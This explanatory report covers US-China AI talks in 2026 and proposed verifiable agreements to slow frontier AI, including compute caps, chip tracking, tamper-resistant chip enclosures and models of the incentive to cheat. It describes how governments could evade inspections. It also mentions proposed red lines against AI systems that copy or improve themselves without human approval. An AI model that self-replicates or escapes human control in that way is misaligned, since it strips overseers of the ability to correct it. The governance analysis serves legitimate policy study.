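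State media want the dialogue to do more. In its commentary *Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI* (2026), China Economic Net hoped the dialogue would lead to better risk assessment, joint research for the public good and eventually global rules. It also argued that technology and trade barriers would only raise the cost of innovation. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, was more guarded at the November dinner where Bessent spoke. He quoted a Chinese saying that "the future is bright, the road is tortuous".

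Some Chinese scientists want much firmer limits than their government has proposed. In March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, met Chinese and Western colleagues in Beijing, and together they proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Such a rule would restrict recursive self-improvement, but neither Washington nor Beijing has adopted it.

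Each side has also suspected the other of using safety as a trick. Trump called fears that AI could wipe out humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese officials and state media said Dario Amodei's warnings were "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They can't both be right, since a general slowdown could hardly give each country an advantage over the other. The tone had softened by the end of September, but this suspicion helps explain why the agreements stop short of anything that would slow AI down.

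### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

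China's position on autonomous weapons is less strict than it sounds. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. Few armed forces would want these. A treaty on those terms would restrict almost none of the drones that both countries are building.

The decision still matters, because the conference works by consensus and either country could have blocked it. The conference is also the only current process involving both governments that could produce a binding limit on a use of AI. But it deals with weapons, so its rules would not restrict the training of frontier models or the pursuit of superintelligence.

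### How far the commitments go

The agreements differ greatly in what they require of each government. Talks require only attendance. A notification channel requires a government to share bad news, and a pledge requires it to behave in a certain way, though nobody can check whether it does. A verifiable limit would restrict a government's actions and let the other side confirm that it is complying.

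| Date | What the governments accepted | Type | Who has described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Government talks on AI risks | Talk | Both |
| May 2024 | The Geneva meeting | Talk | Both |
| November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Pledge | Both, in matching terms |
| May 2026 | A new government dialogue on AI | Talk | China's foreign ministry |
| September 2026 | Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Talk | Both, under different names |
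| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Notification | Both, with no threshold |
| September 2026 | A future memorandum on military crisis communication | Notification | China's foreign ministry |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions | Pledge | Bessent |
| November 2026 | Drafting of UN rules on autonomous weapons | Talk, which could lead to a limit | The UN conference |

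Nothing Washington and Beijing have agreed so far is a verifiable limit. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory that governments avoid arms control when inspections would expose too much, but it does not confirm the theory, because the two governments have never reached the point of arguing about inspections. Trump opposes strong rules whether or not anyone could check them, and Beijing's plan for global governance does not include a cap on frontier AI.

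The record partly supports the view that the contest can stay manageable without binding rules. The two governments opened a safety channel in the same autumn that they stepped up their competition over chips, so the competition did not prevent talks. They also started building the channel before a disaster, whereas Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. But no emergency has yet tested these arrangements, and the earlier dialogue lapsed as soon as a new American president lost interest in it.

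Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce to settle, which may leave little time for AI. Even without a new agreement, they could make the September one more useful by naming the people who will staff the incident channel and deciding what those people must report.

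## Proposed agreements and how they would be checked

Researchers have drafted several verifiable limits on AI that Washington and Beijing could adopt. The two most detailed designs would hold back superintelligence for a decade or more, and both depend on knowing where nearly all the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for. Inspectors could start counting chips now, but nobody can yet reliably check what a large data centre is computing if its owner wants to hide it.

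### From shared reports to a joint pause

The lightest agreements would not restrict AI development. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier During September AI Dialogue* (2026), the Center for American Progress suggested that the two governments share AI research and define which safety concerns are urgent. The incident channel they have since agreed on is a start. Common safety standards would go a little further by having both countries test their models in the same way before release.

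A limit on one military use of AI would be harder to check. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how November's reported promise on military decisions would work. In theory, a chip inside a drone could report what restrictions the drone's software contains, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider it very difficult to ensure that nobody swaps the chip once a war begins.

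Governments could also limit how fast AI improves. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of its compute that a company spends on making models more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts this share from 64% to 19% and uses most of the freed chips to serve customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI research rapidly speeds itself up, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to prepare stricter measures. The proposal is aimed at companies, but two governments could adopt the same cap.

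A cap on training limits the size of any single model, and a joint pause stops new frontier models. Both get harder to police as the two countries add chips, which is why a pause lasts only a limited time in Gan's model.

### A ban above a fixed size

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is close to a joint pause and might have to last for decades. It sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

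- **Above 10^24:** nobody may do it.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24:** developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the work.
- **Below 10^22:** developers need no permission.

The ban would cover new models the size of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using today's models, and companies could still develop specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

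Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of that size would take two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and four years to reach the ban. The limits on chips and training therefore work well together, unless someone secretly links many small clusters.

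Better methods can substitute for bigger computers, so the agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or would help people evade the checks. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. Governments would interview these people, run whistleblower programmes and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar technique would suggest secret research.

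The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join. Each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other. A violator would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, other countries could take stronger measures to disrupt the violator's work. These measures resemble the sabotage threatened under MAIM, but everyone would know in advance which violations could trigger them.

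Scher and colleagues say there is no political will for a halt yet, so they propose building up to one in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Leaders might lift the halt once alignment research had a years-long record of success.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a scenario rather than a draft treaty. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. The project expects superintelligence in 2030 without a deal, according to its launch post.

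In the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI still improves quickly in the early 2030s, then pauses in the middle of the decade, when models are as capable as human geniuses. Researchers use the pause to work on alignment, and the two countries then deploy millions of these systems.

Under the plan, both countries would declare their chips and allow audits of the data centres that hold them, called "whitesites". The regime would track 98.5% of chips, according to the summary. Much of the compute would sit in countries outside the deal, with armed forces watching it, according to the blog post *5 plan a scenarios*. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction". As the name suggests, a country that broke the deal would risk losing its AI hardware.

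Scher and colleagues would ban the most dangerous research, whereas Plan A would make it public. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any researcher can run. If a government disliked what it found, the two countries would discuss it and might agree to ban it. Open research would also let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

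The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this leaves the most important decisions to bargaining power. In the scenario, countries ban a practice when a majority of nations, weighted by their influence, considers it unsafe. The criticism is fair, because a fixed limit can restrain a powerful country even when nobody can pressure it. But a fixed limit requires negotiators to guess now which training methods will be dangerous in 2034.

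| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades | Superintelligence in 2040 |
| Training | Banned above 10^24 operations | Rapid growth, then a pause in the mid-2030s |
| Research | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | Public |
| Chips | More than 16 H100s only at monitored sites | 98.5% tracked through audited sites |
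| Who checks | Coalition inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Both countries, through audits and open research |
| After a breach | Pressure, sanctions, then disruption | Possible destruction of the violator's compute |

### Counting chips and inspecting sites

New chips are relatively easy to track because few factories make them. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a data centre. Chips already in use are harder to find, so Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They reject voluntary declarations because each government would assume that the other was hiding something.

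Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to make sure the chips stay there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, and could start immediately if governments let them in. They could also confirm roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to a trusted server nearby, since a distant chip would take too long to reply. This would require fewer visits, but the technology is at an early stage, and an owner could refuse to install the necessary software.

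Even if 98.5% of chips were tracked, the rest could be enough for several large training runs. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the untracked 1.5% would equal 300,000. At the speed assumed above, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 100 days on about 23,000 H100s, so the untracked chips could do 13 such runs at once. They would probably be scattered among many owners, but a government planning to cheat would try to gather them in one place.

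A government could also hide chips by claiming it had lost them in a fire or to smugglers, and its rival couldn't easily prove otherwise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests designing chips that need a regularly renewed licence to run. Chips reported lost would then stop working, wherever they were, if nobody renewed their licences.

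### Finding out what the chips are doing

A company that declares the chips in its data centre could be using them to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit short of switching the chips off requires audited reports of how companies use them. Even a rule about delaying the use of a new model requires these reports, because a company could break it with unmonitored chips.

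Under this scheme, a company logs the chip-hours, model and type of work for each job. Auditors check the log, and the company publishes totals for each type of work, such as research or customer service. The longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* concedes that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating. Dean and Larsen think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%.

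Chips could supply some of the evidence. Confidential computing, which companies already sell, encrypts data on a chip and lets the chip prove some facts about the software it is running. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia's version did not yet cover jobs spread across several chips, which include all frontier training. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

| Task | Available now | Still needed |
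|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Factory and sales records, inspections | Access to every large site |
| Keeping chips in place | Cameras and repeat visits | Reliable location checks on the chip |
| Confirming what chips compute | Company logs, confidential computing | Audits that can withstand deliberate cheating |
| Enforcing limits | Security processors and some open-source designs | Enclosures that can resist a government's engineers |

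According to the summary of Plan A, the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the plan's own assessment rates core work on inspections, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring as either not started or not on track. Work on preventing information leaks during inspections is rated the same way. Unless leaks can be prevented, governments will have good reason to keep inspectors away, as they have in earlier arms control.

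### Chips that enforce the rules

Petrie and colleagues propose a device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It encloses an AI chip in a sealed case with a second, simpler processor that can read all data entering or leaving the chip. The second processor can sign a statement such as "this model used fewer than 10^24 operations" without revealing the exact number or anything about how the model works. Two governments could then check each other without learning much that would help them compete or attack.

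If someone opens the case, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign statements. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. With different software, the same device can block a forbidden training run. It could also stop working unless it is updated every three months or so.

There are security chips and open-source designs for some of the parts, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that several technical problems remain. The case is probably the hardest part, because physical protection is less developed than cryptography and the attacker might be a government with years to practise.

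Each country would also worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors would watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one sabotaged device if there were 1,000, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. A country that cheated would need many sabotaged devices to train a large model, but perhaps only one to steal an existing model.

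### Which agreement tempts a cheat least?

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement based on these devices. In a verification-based agreement, the chips report how they have been used, but their owner can still use them for anything. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules alone. Aarne and Petrie think the second kind would probably make cheating more tempting, although it sounds safer.

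Their model gives the existing balance a value of 1. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If one state cheats, the race restarts and leads to catastrophe with probability p. Otherwise the cheat wins with probability q. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

W(1 − p)q < 1.

The formula gives the chance of winning that a state would need before cheating became worthwhile:

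| Value of winning (W) | Catastrophe risk of 5% | Risk of 10% | Risk of one in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |

If two rivals are equally matched, one that cheats would still have about a 50% chance of winning even if the other noticed immediately. An agreement in the bottom row therefore fails at risks below one in three, however good the inspectors are. Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5, but they note that it would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. They also treat defeat as equal to catastrophe. Most governments would presumably prefer defeat to catastrophe, which makes cheating more attractive than the table suggests.

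The paper says that no chance of winning would justify cheating once the risk p is above 1/W, but its formula puts that threshold at 1 − 1/W. If W is 1.5, the risk has to exceed 33% to rule out cheating, rather than 67%, so the paper is too pessimistic on this point.

The type of agreement affects q. If chips only report, a state that catches its rival cheating can start racing the same day. If chips enforce the rules, a state might spend years secretly looking for a flaw that unlocks huge numbers of them at once. When it used the flaw, its rival's chips would still be restricted, so the cheating state would have longer to build a lead.

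The argument reverses if breaking the rules for a few hours is enough to win, since the other side then has no time to respond. Aarne and Petrie find such a quick win implausible at present. Unlocked chips have a drawback too, because if the agreement collapsed, both countries could turn all their computing power to forbidden work overnight. Neither kind of agreement helps against a secret data centre full of ordinary chips.

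### What Kaplan's figures mean for compute limits

Compute limits assume that dangerous models need an enormous number of operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan said that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains, though compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

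The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *Anthropic says most Claude models this year used under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called the threshold a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10^25, even though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

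Scher and colleagues' limit is low enough to survive this news for now. A model trained with a tenth of 10^26 operations would still be ten times over their ban. The bigger problem is how long any fixed number can last. They assume that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. Ho and colleagues later estimated about sixfold, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). If research continued at those rates, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today while staying within the limit after:

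| Limit | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10^24 operations | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

Without the ban on research, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. This is the strongest argument for the ban, the part of the agreement that many readers will like least.

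The table may be too pessimistic, because many new techniques work well only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A cap would keep developers from getting the full benefit of such methods.

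Plan A is more vulnerable to unmonitored clusters than the ban on large training runs is, because it publishes new methods and relies on monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued that unmonitored clusters might already be large enough, or might be soon. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan was describing most Claude models, not necessarily the strongest. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could reduce this to 10^26.

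Even if Nesov is right, a secret project has become easier. Training with 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 23,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 30 megawatts and be fairly conspicuous. Training with 10^25 operations in the same time takes about 2,300 chips and 3 megawatts, and the site could pass for an ordinary factory. The AI Futures Project plans to slow algorithmic progress, so the scenario doesn't assume methods improve at today's rate. But the case for waiting until 2040 depended partly on hidden projects being less efficient, and a third LessWrong user concluded that the pause would have to be shorter.

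A cap on research compute would restrict some of the work that a limit on each training run misses, since developers need chips to test new methods. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, if a company cut research from 64% of its compute to 15% and kept the same researchers, progress would fall by about half. That delay would be useful, but AI that does more of the researchers' work could offset it.

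Another option is to measure the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Better methods reduce loss just as more compute does, so measuring loss would capture progress that a count of operations misses. But pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous model.

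### Hidden sites and broken promises

Scher and colleagues think large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, and see this as a reason to act early, because every year of delay adds chips to find and gives governments more reason to hide them. They admit that no one can predict how well the checks would work, and that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and restarting their own.

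A country could also openly withdraw from the agreement and resume training quickly, because both designs leave millions of chips in working order. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. A commenter on Plan A's launch post preferred a middle course of severely restricting the supply of new compute, and thought this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

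Supporters call Plan A "trustless", meaning that neither side could cheat even if it wanted to. Friedman disputes this, because each government would still have to trust the initial chip declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Friedman is right, and even perfect monitoring would show only whether a rival was complying. It would not give a new president, or a country that had just made a breakthrough, a reason to stay in the agreement.

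### Lost benefits and state power

Slowing AI would delay new medicines and other inventions. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten complained that a slowdown would cripple the world's best means of solving problems such as falling birth rates and weak productivity. This is a bigger problem for Scher and colleagues than for Plan A, which lets AI reach the level of human genius first. They answer that existing models and specialized systems would remain available, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction outweighs the benefits lost to a halt. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% could reasonably disagree.

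The loss of freedom is harder to dismiss. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers. They reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could control a superintelligence, which would be a far worse concentration of power. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research. But AI research overlaps much more with ordinary science and business than bomb design does, so the restrictions would affect many more people.

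Plan A regulates chips more than ideas. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Astral Codex Ten answers readers who had compared chip tracking to a "global panopticon". It argues that companies own most large AI chips, and that registering them is much less intrusive than watching what people do on their laptops.

One commenter on the launch post wanted Plan A to restrict the spread of research as well, with Chinese officials working inside American laboratories and American officials inside Chinese ones. One of the plan's authors replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter saw a danger to the deal if researchers found a very efficient way to build superintelligence and only the two governments knew about it, since each could then use the method in secret.

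### Giving up the American lead

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Plan A also cedes that lead, by letting dozens of companies catch up. This is the most serious objection to both proposals for anyone who thinks a lead could become decisive.

They reply that the lead isn't worth much. They estimate that the United States could pause alone for only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and they don't think anyone could control the AI that a race would produce. The first point is well supported for today's models but less convincing for the moment when AI takes over AI research, when a six-month lead might matter most.

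Aarne and Petrie's model shows what could persuade the leading country to sign an agreement. Suppose Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a race and values victory at 1.5 times the existing balance. It should still prefer an agreement if it thinks the race carries more than about a 17% risk of catastrophe. If it thinks the risk is lower, Beijing could offer concessions on other matters to make up the difference.

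Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to permanent second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a deal that binds both sides. That threat depends on chip controls, which will become less effective as China's chip industry improves. Washington would therefore have more leverage now than in a few years, but it would have to offer to relax the controls that keep it ahead.
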